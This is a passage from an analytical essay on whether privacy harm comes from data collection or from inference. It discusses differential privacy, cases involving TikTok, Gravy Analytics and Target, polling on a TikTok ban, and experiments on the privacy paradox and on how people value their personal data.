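A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so a result that had a 10% chance without the mother's record has at most an 11.05% chance with it. An outsider would have been almost as likely to draw any given conclusion from the result if she had stayed out.

The standard would hide the mother's record among the 2,000 new parents but would not prevent the inference. Her record raises the count of parents who finished the video from 1,199 to 1,200. With ε at 0.1, the usual method adds noise of about 10 to that count, so nobody can tell from it whether she was included. But an error of 10 in 2,000 changes the finishing rate by only half a percentage point, so the software can still recognise the next new parent almost as well as before.

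Cynthia Dwork, one of the computer scientists who introduced the standard in 2006, defends this with the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes now expects him to cost more and raises his premium. The study may have hurt him, but it would have reached the same finding without him, so he would pay the same premium whether or not he took part. Dwork therefore says that the study has not leaked his information. The insurer already knew that he smoked, and it learned from the study only a fact about smokers in general.

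If learning about a person from other people's data were a violation of privacy, medical research would violate the privacy of everyone it describes, and a guarantee against such learning would rule out the research. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) similarly notes that a differentially private analysis may reveal a lot about a dataset as a whole while revealing little about any one person, whereas protecting a whole group would prevent the release of almost all information, including group statistics.

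Most specialists seem to accept Dwork's boundary, at least for their own work. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) asked 13 experts how to measure the privacy of artificial records that imitate a real dataset. Eleven agreed that the risk of revealing someone's attributes is meaningful only for people who are in the data, one disagreed, and one was uncertain. They were deciding what the publisher of a dataset should measure, which is a narrower question than who can be hurt. However, the framework also cites a legal analysis on which inferring information about people outside the data could count as a privacy violation, though an American law against it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

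*You Still See Me* (2024) quotes Dwork's 2011 remark that what a database is designed to teach can indirectly damage someone who isn't in it. So she and Mühlhoff agree that the smoker's premium is a harm but disagree about whether to call it a loss of privacy.

Mühlhoff thinks the name matters because of how companies use it. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he argues that profiling depends on models that a company can run on anybody, not on identifying people in the training data, and that a company can build such models under differential privacy. A promise of rigorous protection may persuade people to share more sensitive data, which improves the predictions about everyone else. He suggests that industry promotes the technique for this reason, but he offers no evidence of that motive.

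The smoker's case needs three things: a study of other people, a record that this man smokes, and an insurer's decision to charge smokers more. Differential privacy governs the study, which few people would want to stop. Anyone who objects to the premium is objecting to the insurer's having the record or to its pricing. *Untangling Privacy* (2020) similarly questions whether privacy explains what is wrong when an employer rejects an applicant over a health trait inferred from other data, or a landlord screens out tenants using a proxy for their religion, though people usually describe these as privacy problems. The applicant would have just as much reason to complain if she had told the employer about her health and he had rejected her for it. Still, the inference took away her option to keep quiet, which is hard to describe as anything but a loss of privacy.

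### The argument that collection does the harm

Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans take the opposite view in *Why Collection Matters* (Future of Privacy Forum, *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection*, 2021). They argue that surveillance is harmful in practice even before anyone misuses the results. Once a company holds data, thieves may steal it, employees may abuse it, the company may use it for a new purpose, and the government may demand it. People who know their data is being collected may also change their behavior. A mother who believes that TikTok logs every second may avoid a video about postnatal depression that would have helped her.

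Most of these are risks of later use, so someone who blames inference could accept them all and say that collection only makes the harm possible. Brookman and Hans would reply that collection is also the last point at which a person has any control. A company can decide in 2026 to run new software over logs from 2020, and the people in the logs will not hear about it. Nobody can list all the inferences that a stored record will support, as Solow-Niederman points out about innocuous data, and this is a reason to store less.

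A stricter version of the view holds that watching someone is wrong regardless of the consequences. A landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom wrongs her even if he learns nothing from the film and shows it to nobody. It is hard to explain that wrong by any inference. The example shows that collecting data can be wrong in itself, but not that it always is. TikTok is a less clear case, because the mother knows that the app responds to what she does on it, and probably no person ever looks at her log.

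People who blame inference can accept this. Zeide (2024) reviews Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy* in *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*. In the book, Cofone criticises the law for recognising in theory that privacy is valuable in itself but protecting it only as a means to something else. He also grants in his newer article that exposure alone can be enough to cause harm, for example when an abuser finds a victim's current address on a data broker's website.

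A data breach can expose people who never gave the company their data. When hackers got into the family-matching feature of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, the breach also affected customers' relatives, some of whom may not have known that the company had information about them. *You Still See Me* uses the case to show how data protection overlooks one person's influence on another. The data externality here came with an ordinary theft, and if the company had stored less data, the breach would have exposed fewer customers and fewer relatives.

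### Journalists tracked by ByteDance staff

In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that some of its employees, trying to find the source of leaks, had looked at the TikTok data of journalists who covered the company. They used the journalists' IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is, to check whether the journalists had been near ByteDance employees suspected of leaking. They didn't find the source, and the company dismissed four people over the episode. US officials later cited it against TikTok.

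The harm here came from the raw data. The employees did not use the recommender system or anything it had inferred about the journalists' tastes. They wanted to infer that a particular employee had met a particular reporter, and although they failed, the journalists were still wronged. A law against profiling would not have protected the journalists, but deleting old IP addresses sooner or letting fewer employees see them might have.

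The case also fits contextual integrity. A video app needs its users' IP addresses to send them videos, and few people mind. The same addresses became alarming when an internal investigations team obtained them.

### Gravy Analytics

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Gravy Analytics, a company that traded in location data. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company for collecting and selling people's locations even where they had not consented. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data, which came from thousands of apps, including Candy Crush, Tinder and several pregnancy trackers.

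The hackers took raw records, and raw location records are enough to cause harm. If a phone spends every night at one address and every other Tuesday at a cancer clinic, anyone with a map can work out who is ill. That is an inference, but it takes no model and no data about other people. Solove's argument that nothing follows from the data alone fits a log of cooking videos well but location records badly. In practice, a company that collects precise locations has already collected where people live, see doctors and go to church.

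According to the Commission, Gravy Analytics was also selling inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views before the breach, based on where they had been. Those sales could harm people even without a theft. The case therefore supports both sides, but the breach put the most people at risk, which supports the argument about collection. Most of them face a risk of harm but have no known injury so far.

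### TikTok's list of people who watched gay content

The Wall Street Journal, citing former employees, reported in May 2023 that some TikTok employees had for at least a year been able to see on an internal dashboard which users watched videos the company filed under gay topics. Some staff had complained to managers, partly because they feared that someone could use the information for blackmail. TikTok said that it did not identify users' sexual orientation from what they watched, that an interest in a subject is not an identity, and that it had since deleted the dashboard in the US.

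In this case the danger came from inference. The records were ordinary observed data, a user's ID and the videos played. TikTok's reply is literally reasonable, because it had labelled the videos rather than the people. But a blackmailer would have read the list as a list of gay people, and would not have cared that it also contained their friends, their parents and people who just liked the jokes. Mühlhoff and Cofone are right that a prediction can hurt without being true, because those viewers would have been harmed by someone else's wrong guess, like the midwives and grandparents who finish baby videos.

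An employee could do harm because somebody had sorted the videos under a readable heading and linked it to user IDs. The feed works without readable labels, and he would have found nothing he could use in the embeddings behind it. This case therefore supports limits on what companies infer in readable form and on who can see it. It is weaker evidence about the feed itself. The Journal's report also described a risk that employees had raised, not actual harm to a user.

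### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known example of a harmful inference has the weakest evidence. In 2012, Charles Duhigg reported in the New York Times on how Target predicted its customers' pregnancies and due dates. His report included a story about a man near Minneapolis who complained to his local Target that the company was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. In the story, the man apologised a few days later, having found out that she was pregnant.

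Writers on privacy have repeated this ever since. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) states as fact that Target discovered the girl's pregnancy from the similarity between her shopping and that of other pregnant women. *Pre-read* (2020), a set of course notes, more cautiously calls the story an anecdote. Duhigg heard it from an employee who took part in the conversation with the father. Neither the father nor the daughter has told it publicly, and nothing in it shows that the coupons came from a prediction.

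The coupons could have reached the girl by chance. Suppose a shop sent baby coupons at random to 100,000 households with a teenage daughter, and 1% of those daughters were pregnant. A thousand pregnant girls would then get coupons that looked like a prediction, and one angry father would be enough to produce the story. To rule this out, someone would need to know how often Target sent such coupons to girls who weren't pregnant, and Target has never published its error rates. Duhigg's account of the prediction programme is better supported, because a statistician who worked on it described it to him.

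If the story is true, the trouble began when Target inferred that the girl was pregnant, but she was exposed only when the coupons arrived at the house she shared with her father. He would have learned nothing from the coupons if Target had kept its prediction on its own computers. A receipt for a pregnancy test left on the kitchen table would have revealed as much, without anyone making an inference.

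Duhigg reports that when Target worried customers would be upset, it kept predicting pregnancies but began printing the baby coupons among offers for things like lawnmowers and wine glasses, so that they looked random. The company found that pregnant women would use the coupons as long as they didn't think anyone had been spying on them.

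## What do people say and do about data collection by social media?

Target disguised its baby coupons because it expected customers to mind being spied on. Most Americans tell pollsters that they do mind, but most of them also keep using services that record what they do. In early 2025, some TikTok users responded to a law meant to keep their data from China by signing up for another Chinese app.

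### What Americans tell pollsters about their data

In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that 81% of US adults thought the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. Its report *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), based on a May 2023 survey of 5,101 adults from its American Trends Panel, found that 81% were concerned about how companies used the data they collected. Two thirds said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with it, up from 59% in 2019. In the same survey, 73% felt they had little or no control over what companies did with their data, and 79% felt the same about the government, both down slightly from 2019.

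Pew Research Center found that 72% of respondents favoured more regulation of what companies can do with customers' personal information, while 7% wanted less. Republicans (68%) were nearly as likely as Democrats (78%) to favour more regulation, which is unusual for a question about regulating business.

Between 2019 and 2023, the share of adults concerned about how the government used their data rose from 64% to 71%. Among Republicans it rose from 63% to 77%, while among Democrats it hardly changed, from 66% to 65%. The presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat during that period. Agencies probably did not change their methods much in those four years, so many Republicans seem to have been reacting to who held the data. Arguments over the pandemic and the FBI could also have contributed.

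Nearly all these questions are about data that companies "collect" or what they "do with" it, so someone worried about a stolen card number and someone worried about a feed guessing she is pregnant would give the same answer. A few of Pew's questions come closer to inference. In 2019 it asked whether it was acceptable for a social media company to monitor posts for signs of depression so it could direct people to counselling, and more people called this unacceptable than acceptable. It also asked whether the government could collect data on all Americans to assess who might be a terrorist threat, and more people called this acceptable than unacceptable. Both schemes draw conclusions about people from their records, so the purpose and the recipient seem to have mattered more than the inference. But both schemes also involve collection, and neither question separates collection from inference.

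In 2023 Pew asked people who had heard of artificial intelligence about companies using it to analyse personal information. About eight in ten expected companies to use the information in ways that people would not be comfortable with. This answer is about use in general, so it does not show that people object more to inferences than to collection. Polls of this kind also cannot show how people would react to their own profiles.

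### Support for a TikTok ban

Pew has asked four times whether people would support the US government banning TikTok, each time questioning several thousand adults. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) gives the whole series:

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
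| March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Three quarters of the fall in support came in the first six months, before Congress had passed anything. Pew ran its first survey in the days around the testimony of TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, to Congress on 23 March 2023, and the publicity may have temporarily raised support. After those six months, support was surprisingly steady. Between August 2024 and March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the divestiture law and TikTok went offline for part of a weekend, yet support rose by only two points, which could be sampling error.

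TikTok users and non-users disagree sharply about a ban. CNN (2023) reported that in the March 2023 survey, 56% of users opposed a ban and 19% supported it, while only 11% of non-users opposed it. Overall support was 50%, so support among non-users must have been a little over 60%, about 45 points higher than among users. At that gap, each percentage point of adults who joined TikTok would have lowered national support by a little under half a point. TikTok's share of adults rose from 33% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, which accounts for about two points of the 16-point fall in support. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people changing their minds.

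Pew Research Center (2025) found that 49% of adults saw TikTok as a threat to national security, down from 59% in 2023.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked people for the first time why they supported or opposed a ban. It gave supporters four possible reasons and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The risk to users' data security was a major reason for 83%, Chinese ownership for 75%, inaccurate information on the app for 54%, and the time people spend on it for 46%. Among opponents, 74% gave free speech as a major reason, 63% the information and entertainment that TikTok provides, 61% the lack of evidence of a threat, and 48% the harm to people who earn a living on the app.

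The 83% is limited evidence that people care about their data because it covers only supporters of a ban. They were 34% of adults, so about 28% of all adults wanted a ban largely because of data security. The reasons also overlap. If 83% chose data security and 75% chose Chinese ownership, at least 58% must have chosen both, and we can't tell from their answers whether they minded TikTok having the data or China being able to get it. None of the four reasons mentions what TikTok infers about people or how it picks their videos, so supporters who feared the algorithm most could only choose other reasons.

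Support for a TikTok ban was higher in a poll that included the option of a sale. In late September 2025, RMG Research polled 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service (2025), and 52% favoured a law banning TikTok unless it was sold to a US buyer, well above Pew's 34%. Part of the difference may come from polling registered voters rather than all adults, but the sale condition probably matters more, since people who mainly object to the Chinese owner can support a ban that a sale would prevent. The question also wrongly dated the law's passage to "earlier this year", although Congress passed it in April 2024.

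The same poll found that 60% of voters favoured the deal President Trump had just announced to put TikTok's US business under American investors, while 24% opposed it. Support was 78% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats. But the pollsters introduced the deal by repeating the administration's claim that Americans could now use TikTok without fear of Chinese control, so some of the 60% may have been agreeing with that description.

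TikTok users cared less about who owned the app. Forrester's *The Tale Of Turmoil Ends* describes a February 2025 survey in which 67% of US users planned to keep using it whoever the buyer was, and 43% thought it would be good if Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, bought it. All these polls predate the sale, which closed in January 2026. Pew still had to use its 2025 figures on a ban when it summarised American opinion that March.

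### The privacy paradox

Researchers often find that people who say they care about privacy give their information away. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews the early studies, though it disputes the usual interpretation of them. In a simulated online shop, people who had said they were very concerned about privacy disclosed as much as people who had said they were not. In another study, nearly 90% of respondents were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public.

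The best-known experiment took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, when students arranged to give every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the sign-up to test how the 4,494 students handled privacy. They asked some of them for friends' email addresses and offered free pizza to a random part of that group. Students could protect their friends by entering addresses that didn't work. In the 2017 version of the paper, subtitled *Small Money, Small Costs, Small Talk*, the offer of pizza cut the share of students who did this by about half.

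The "small costs" arose when students chose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. The wallets differed in whether a company, the government or the general public could follow the owner's payments. The researchers showed them in random order, and students tended to pick one near the top, often against their stated preferences. The "small talk" was reassuring information about privacy protection that was irrelevant to the choice. Students who saw it did less to avoid surveillance, whatever they had said about privacy beforehand.

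MIS Quarterly published the paper in 2026 as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, with Alex Moehring as an additional author. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) still say that people easily give up private data for small incentives, but they now put more emphasis on how companies present a choice. A summary by MIT's business school gives the wallet order and the reassurance, but not the pizza, as the paper's two main findings. Athey and colleagues conclude that laws relying on "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what it does and lets them decide, are unlikely to work, since giving people more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

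The pizza experiment is a weaker test of concern about data collection than its fame suggests. Students who took the pizza in exchange for their friends' email addresses gave up their friends' privacy, like the older sister in the model of correlated data. Very little can be inferred from an email address, and nothing embarrassing. If the friends were fellow students, their addresses were probably easy to look up. The experiment shows that a small reward can outweigh people's concern about the collection of a harmless fact. It doesn't show what the students would have done if the researchers had asked for a week of their friends' viewing history.

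### Why critics reject the paradox

One explanation for why people object to data collection but still share their data is that they are resigned to it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a 2015 University of Pennsylvania study by Joseph Turow and colleagues, found that 58% of American internet users both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. In a 2023 Pew survey, 61% of respondents doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference, and 56% said they often clicked "agree" without reading a privacy policy.

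When refusing data collection is difficult or pointless, people who are resigned to it behave the same way as people who don't care. Making refusal easy helps distinguish the two groups. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Users could refuse with one tap, and the analytics company Flurry estimated that about three quarters of them worldwide did. That result is hard to explain by indifference, although people may also refuse a prompt by reflex.

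A field experiment with cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking files, gives a more mixed result. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) varied the banners at random and found that hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. This supports critics who say that companies manufacture consent. But when the banner did not push visitors either way, they still accepted all cookies more than half the time. Many people evidently don't mind, or don't mind enough to spend time on the choice.

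Cofone instead argues that people disclose information because they can't tell what harm will follow. He designed an experiment to test this against the common explanation that people are tempted by immediate rewards and regret it later. In an online survey, 357 Americans could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or take a $5 voucher and keep both private. They could also put off the choice for a week and receive more information about the website first. Everyone got the voucher on the same date, so choosing early didn't get them the reward sooner.

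One group could choose early or late at no cost. A second group lost a dollar by waiting, and a third lost a dollar by choosing early. Cofone reasoned that people who fear temptation should pay to lock in the private option early, and that people who are uncertain should pay to wait. In the second group, 14.4% paid to wait, and in the third, 10% paid to lock in the private voucher. He reads the results as evidence for uncertainty, mostly because the share who waited rose from 22% when both options were free to 61% when choosing early cost a dollar, but fell only to 14.4% when waiting did.

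The experiment supports this less firmly than Cofone suggests. Seventeen people paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in privacy, and a gap that size would arise by chance about three times in ten. The jump to 61% would also be expected if people didn't care about privacy at all, since waiting a week earned that group a dollar. In the same group, 29% took the $6 public voucher immediately, although they could have had $7 for the same disclosure by answering an email later. If so many people will give up a dollar to be finished with the survey, the 10% or 14% who chose another option at the same price may have done so as much from impatience or inattention as from any view about privacy.

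Cofone deliberately chose a harmless disclosure to isolate people's wish to keep information private for its own sake. His theory matters more when the consequences of disclosure are serious and hard to foresee, as with the new mother's viewing log.

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Solove argues that the paradox does not exist because the studies compare two different things. A person who gives her address for a loyalty card is deciding about one risk in one setting, whereas a survey asks how much she values privacy in general. She can think that the shop will do her no harm and still want strict rules for data brokers. Solove adds that nobody could finish managing their privacy company by company, so people who don't try have not shown that they don't care.

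He is right that selling an email address for pizza does not contradict wanting a privacy law. But his argument makes concern about privacy very hard to disprove. If no choice in a particular setting counts against a general attitude, then only surveys can measure the attitude, and people can say in a survey that they care without giving anything up. A compromise is to look at choices that bear directly on the disputed issue, made by people who knew what was at stake. TikTok's users have faced two such choices, though neither was a perfect test.

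### The move to RedNote in January 2025

The divestiture law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US business. In the week before the deadline, Americans who called themselves "TikTok refugees" began joining Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese app for videos, photographs and shopping advice. By 13 January it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

RedNote was an odd choice for people leaving TikTok because of a law about Chinese access to data. The app is run by a Shanghai company, mostly in Mandarin for users in China, and is subject to the same Chinese laws that US officials feared would force ByteDance to hand over records. Many newcomers knew this and joked about it, offering their data to the Chinese government or saying goodbye to the "Chinese spy" they imagined was watching them on TikTok.

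It is unclear how many people moved to RedNote. Reuters reported, citing a person close to the company, that more than 700,000 new users joined in two days. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that RedNote had about 3.4 million daily users in the US on 13 January, up from fewer than 700,000 the day before. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many of the extra 2.7 million daily users already had accounts that they had not been using. Even the higher estimate is less than 4% of TikTok's usual US audience, which Similarweb later put at around 92 million people a day.

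TikTok went offline late on 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. It was missing from Apple's and Google's app stores until mid-February, but anyone who still had the app could use it. RedNote's American audience shrank quickly after TikTok returned. MediaPost's *TikTok Downloads, Revenue Surge After Return to U.S. App Stores* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing a sharp rebound in downloads, use and spending within weeks of the relisting.

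The move to RedNote is the best behavioural evidence for the view that people care little about who holds their data. The new users almost certainly knew that RedNote was Chinese, and Congress had spent a year warning about the danger of Chinese access. They could have moved to Instagram or YouTube instead, which are American and also offer feeds of short videos.

But some of them chose RedNote because it was Chinese. They were angry at a law that they thought violated their free speech, and joining a Chinese app was an easy way to mock it. A person who gives an app her data in protest may still be annoyed to learn that her phone company sells it. The newcomers were also far from typical. They came from the group of users most opposed to a ban, so they were unlikely to include people who feared Beijing, and some only wanted a look. In Pew's survey six weeks later, a third of all adults still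 supported a ban, and most of those gave Chinese ownership as a major reason.

The episode is even weaker evidence of how people feel about inference. RedNote had no viewing history for Americans when they joined, so it could infer far less about them than TikTok could. The refugees might have enjoyed the fresh start if they disliked being profiled, but they would have missed TikTok if they liked how well it predicted their tastes. Their quick return is consistent with the second possibility, but they may also have gone back for the friends, creators and language they were used to.

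The move to RedNote supports a practical criticism of the law. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, argues in *The TikTok saga* that restricting one platform shifts demand to others, sometimes ones with less oversight. The law was meant to reduce Chinese access to users' data, but it briefly increased that access for the few million people who tried RedNote.

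### The January 2026 privacy policy

A year later, on 23 January 2026, TikTok users in the US opened the app to find new terms from the joint venture that had just taken over, and had to tap "Agree" to continue. The privacy policy listed "citizenship or immigration status" among the sensitive information that the company might process, along with racial origin, religious beliefs, health diagnoses, sexual orientation and transgender status. Users posted screenshots and called for a boycott.

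*TikTok users panic over the app's 'immigration data' collection* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Paromita Pain, a professor of global media, who found the immigration wording in several earlier versions of TikTok's privacy policy, including the one from August 2024. The wording is there because California's privacy law lists certain kinds of information as sensitive, and the state added immigration status to that list in 2024. The change was meant to protect immigrants, but the wording that resulted frightened them.

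Creative Collaboration's *Does TikTok's new Terms of Service track race, gender identity* (2026) prints the old and new clauses together. Both cover information that users disclose "in survey responses" or in their own content, and both list nearly the same categories. This is mostly provided data, such as a man's remark in a video that his visa has expired. Neither clause covers what TikTok might infer about a man who never mentions his visa but watches videos about asylum hearings every night. A later version of the policy, reproduced by the tracking service ConductAtlas, adds that users may choose whether to include sensitive information in what they post, but that choice doesn't affect what TikTok might infer from what they watch.

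Other parts of the policy were new, and they widened collection:

- TikTok could now collect precise location if the user allowed it. The 2024 policy had said that current versions of the app did not collect GPS data from US users. An interview published by the University of Virginia explains that the old method, based on internet addresses, was generally accurate only to the level of a city, whereas GPS can place a phone within several metres. The feature had not launched when the policy appeared, and users would have to switch it on.
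- The company could use personal data to target advertisements outside the app as well as inside it.
- Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, list further additions, including users' exchanges with the app's AI features, what they do on websites opened inside the app, and information from sellers and payment providers. They also point out that TikTok's European policy had covered precise location since October 2025.

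Much of the public alarm was therefore about the part of the policy that had changed least. That clause had been in force for more than a year, so an increase in data collection could not have caused the reaction to it. This makes the episode weaker evidence about how people respond to data collection.

People did act on the alarm for a while. Average daily uninstalls in the US nearly tripled between 22 and 28 January, to 195% above the average for the previous 90 days, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Digiday. Without the starting number, it is hard to tell how many people left. If, hypothetically, 100,000 people normally deleted the app each day, about 1.4 million more than usual would have deleted it that week, or 1.5% of the daily audience.

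TikTok's US audience figures dipped for less than two weeks. *TikTok US usage rebounds to 90 million after ownership transition* (Gülen, 2026) reports Similarweb's estimate that daily US users fell from a typical 92 million to between 86 and 88 million just after the change of ownership, a drop of 4% to 7%. By 4 February they were back above 90 million.

The policy did not cause all of the dip. A data centre failed in the same days, and people may have stopped opening the app because it wasn't working. The small growth of rival apps suggests that few of the missing users went looking for a more private one. Digital Watch's *User activity stabilises as TikTok recovers from transition disruption* reports that UpScrolled, one of the rivals that got the most attention, peaked at 138,500 users, at most 3% or 4% of the number TikTok had temporarily lost.

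The timing suggests that users cared who received their data. The clause had applied for more than a year while ByteDance ran the app, without causing a comparable panic. The panic came after a group that included Oracle took over. Patrick K. Lin, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, stresses that Oracle began as a CIA project and holds contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the immigration agency ICE. ICE was then expanding its operations in Minnesota, where federal agents shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti, the day after the new terms appeared. In December, another agency in the department had proposed requiring some foreign visitors to hand over five years of their social media history. Immigrants therefore had good reason to worry about the US government learning their status, even if they had not minded the Chinese government knowing it.

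That would fit contextual integrity well, because the type of information stayed the same while the likely recipient changed. It would also make January 2026 the reverse of the ban debate, in which most supporters of a ban worried about China. But Pain offers another explanation, that TikTok forced people to accept the policy and so drew attention to sections many of them had never read. On that account, users would have been just as alarmed in 2024 if someone had shown them the clause then. This is close to the claim that people object once they see what a company knows, but these users saw a list of categories in a legal document, not what TikTok had concluded about them.

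The number of daily users can also recover without the people who left coming back, because new people join. Apptopia, an app-analytics company, found that the rate at which people stopped using TikTok in the US was 47% higher in December 2025 than in January of that year, while the monthly audience shrank by only 0.7% a month on average. Apptopia assumes that many of those who left later came back. Some of the people who deleted the app in January 2026 probably did too, either because they learned that the wording was old or because their friends, and in some cases their income, were still on TikTok.

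## When experiments separate collection from use, which do people mind?

In January 2026, TikTok's US business changed owners, introduced a new privacy policy and had a data centre failure within a few days, so nobody can say for certain which of these made people delete the app. Experimenters can change one thing at a time. Some have paid people for their data under different conditions, and others have asked people to rate hypothetical advertising systems.

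### Lin's gift cards

As set out in the first section, a person shares her data if the payment exceeds her dislike of sharing plus what she expects to lose once the firm knows her type. Lin designed an experiment to measure the dislike and the expected loss separately, in dollars.

A researcher who wants to learn what kind of people refuse to reveal their income has to know the income of those who refuse. Lin solved this with a two-stage survey. In the first stage, members of an online panel took what looked like an ordinary market research survey from the University of Chicago. They compared smartwatches, said how likely they were to buy a digital device in the next three months, and answered personal questions, such as their income and number of children. They could choose "prefer not to say". Only in the second stage were they asked whether they would share their answers with a smartwatch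 maker, which Lin had invented. They ticked a box for each answer they agreed to share, and they couldn't go back to change anything.

Each tick raised a person's chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, and the cards averaged $33, so a tick was worth about 33 cents. One group got this reward whatever their answers showed. They had never heard of the company and had little reason to expect to deal with it, so Lin treats their reluctance to share as intrinsic. A second group read that the company wanted high-income customers who planned to buy a device. Their chance of winning rose if the answers they shared fitted that description and fell if they didn't. Lin assigned people to the groups at random, so any difference in what the groups shared should come from what the company would learn about them.

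Lin analysed 2,583 of the 4,142 people who started, after excluding duplicates and the fastest respondents. About 95% of them had told the university their income. When the company offered nothing, only 36% of the first group would share their income with it, and 29% the number of children they had. With a reward, the figures rose to 56% and 53%. The drop in sharing when only the recipient changed fits contextual integrity. But the boxes started empty, so some people may not have bothered to tick them. When Lin gave other participants boxes that were already ticked, almost everyone shared everything.

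To turn ticks into dollars, Lin fitted a model that predicts how likely each person is to share each answer. Dislike of sharing lowers the likelihood and the reward raises it. For the second group, the model also counts what people expect to gain or lose by revealing their type. Software then looks for the strengths of these influences that best reproduce the choices people made. Dividing the dislike by the effect of one dollar gives a price. With invented numbers, if dislike counts for 0.6 and each dollar for 0.4, the person needs $1.50. Lin let the dislike vary with characteristics such as race and income, so the model produces a range of prices for each answer:

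| Answer | Average price | Price that would satisfy 97.5% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | $2.37 | $4.31 |
| Income | $1.87 | $3.82 |
| Plans to buy a device | $1.83 | $5.08 |
| Education | $1.23 | $2.85 |
| Zip code | $0.99 | $2.92 |
| Race | $0.98 | $2.95 |
| Relationship status | $0.69 | $2.89 |
| Age | $0.26 | $2.72 |
| Gender | $0.14 | $2.19 |

Some people mind much more than the average. Half of the participants would reveal their gender for less than a cent, but a few would want more than $2. Lin adds up the average prices to get $10.34 for the whole set of answers, and the higher prices to get $29.72. In a simulation of a smartwatch seller, Lin estimates that each missing answer is worth only about 27 cents to the firm, so most people's data would cost the firm more than it was worth.

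The dollar figures are less reliable than the order of the list. The model puts the average price for sharing the number of children at $2.37, yet 53% of people shared it for an average offer of 33 cents. The model has a separate term for the effect of being offered anything at all, so its estimate of the value of a dollar comes only from differences between larger and smaller gift cards. If the whole increase, from 29% with no offer to 53%, were treated as the effect of the 33 cents, the typical price would be around 30 cents.

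People did respond to what the company would learn. When the company paid more to people who planned to buy a device, those people shared their plans more often, and people who didn't plan to buy shared theirs less often. The same rule made no significant difference overall to whether people shared their income. Lin concludes that people judge the consequences of sharing correctly, on average, when a firm explains them in plain language. The model's estimates of what people believed are close to the true reward, which was two extra percentage points for each step up in income or buying plans. But the estimate for income is compatible with anything from 0.11 to 3.99 points, so people may have ignored the rule or thought it twice as generous as it was.

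The size of the instrumental part depends on what the firm does with the data. In the experiment it was a matter of cents. When Lin simulated a seller that used the data to set each customer's price for a smartwatch, it came to between $20 and $50 for each answer, many times the average dislike of sharing. Those figures are the model's estimate of what customers who understood the pricing would have at stake, and Lin did not observe customers acting on them. They suggest that if people knew a shop would use their data to set prices, they would worry far more about the use than the collection.

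When simulated customers refused to share their data, the seller could still infer something from the refusal itself. A seller that inferred nothing from refusals would charge these customers $179 on average. One that treated a refusal as a clue about the customer would charge $194, close to the $199 it would charge if it knew everything about them.

Lin's participants typed in every fact themselves, and the company inferred only whether they were likely customers. The prices therefore measure how much people dislike a company having information they provided. They don't measure how much people dislike being watched or having a company infer what they chose not to say, as a recommendation feed does.

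### Six ways to show an advertisement

Jerath and colleagues did ask people about being watched. They described one of six advertising practices to each respondent and asked whether the respondent felt it violated their privacy, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). The first study, in February 2023, had 1,751 American respondents.

| Practice | What the system records | How it chooses the advertisements | Average rating | Respondents |
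|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ads, no tracking | Nothing | There are none | 1.86 | 265 |
| Untargeted ads | Nothing | Without using any data about the person | 2.10 | 239 |
| Contextual targeting | Only that the person is on this website | By the content of the website | 2.72 | 481 |
| Group targeting on the device | Browsing on other websites, kept on the person's device | By an interest group the person belongs to | 4.47 | 275 |
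| Individual targeting on the device | Browsing on other websites, kept on the person's device | By the person's own profile | 4.56 | 247 |
| Behavioural targeting | Browsing on other websites, which leaves the device | By the person's own profile | 5.22 | 244 |

The two systems that keep data on the device imitate technologies that Google developed as a more private replacement for ordinary tracking and mostly abandoned in October 2025. Respondents thought these systems were nearly as bad as ordinary tracking.

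Jerath and colleagues repeated the study twice in the US in 2023, with 1,725 and 1,717 people, and once in the European Union, with 1,745. The six practices ranked in the same order every time. The European average for each practice was within 0.16 points of the American one, even though Europeans have a reputation for caring more about privacy.

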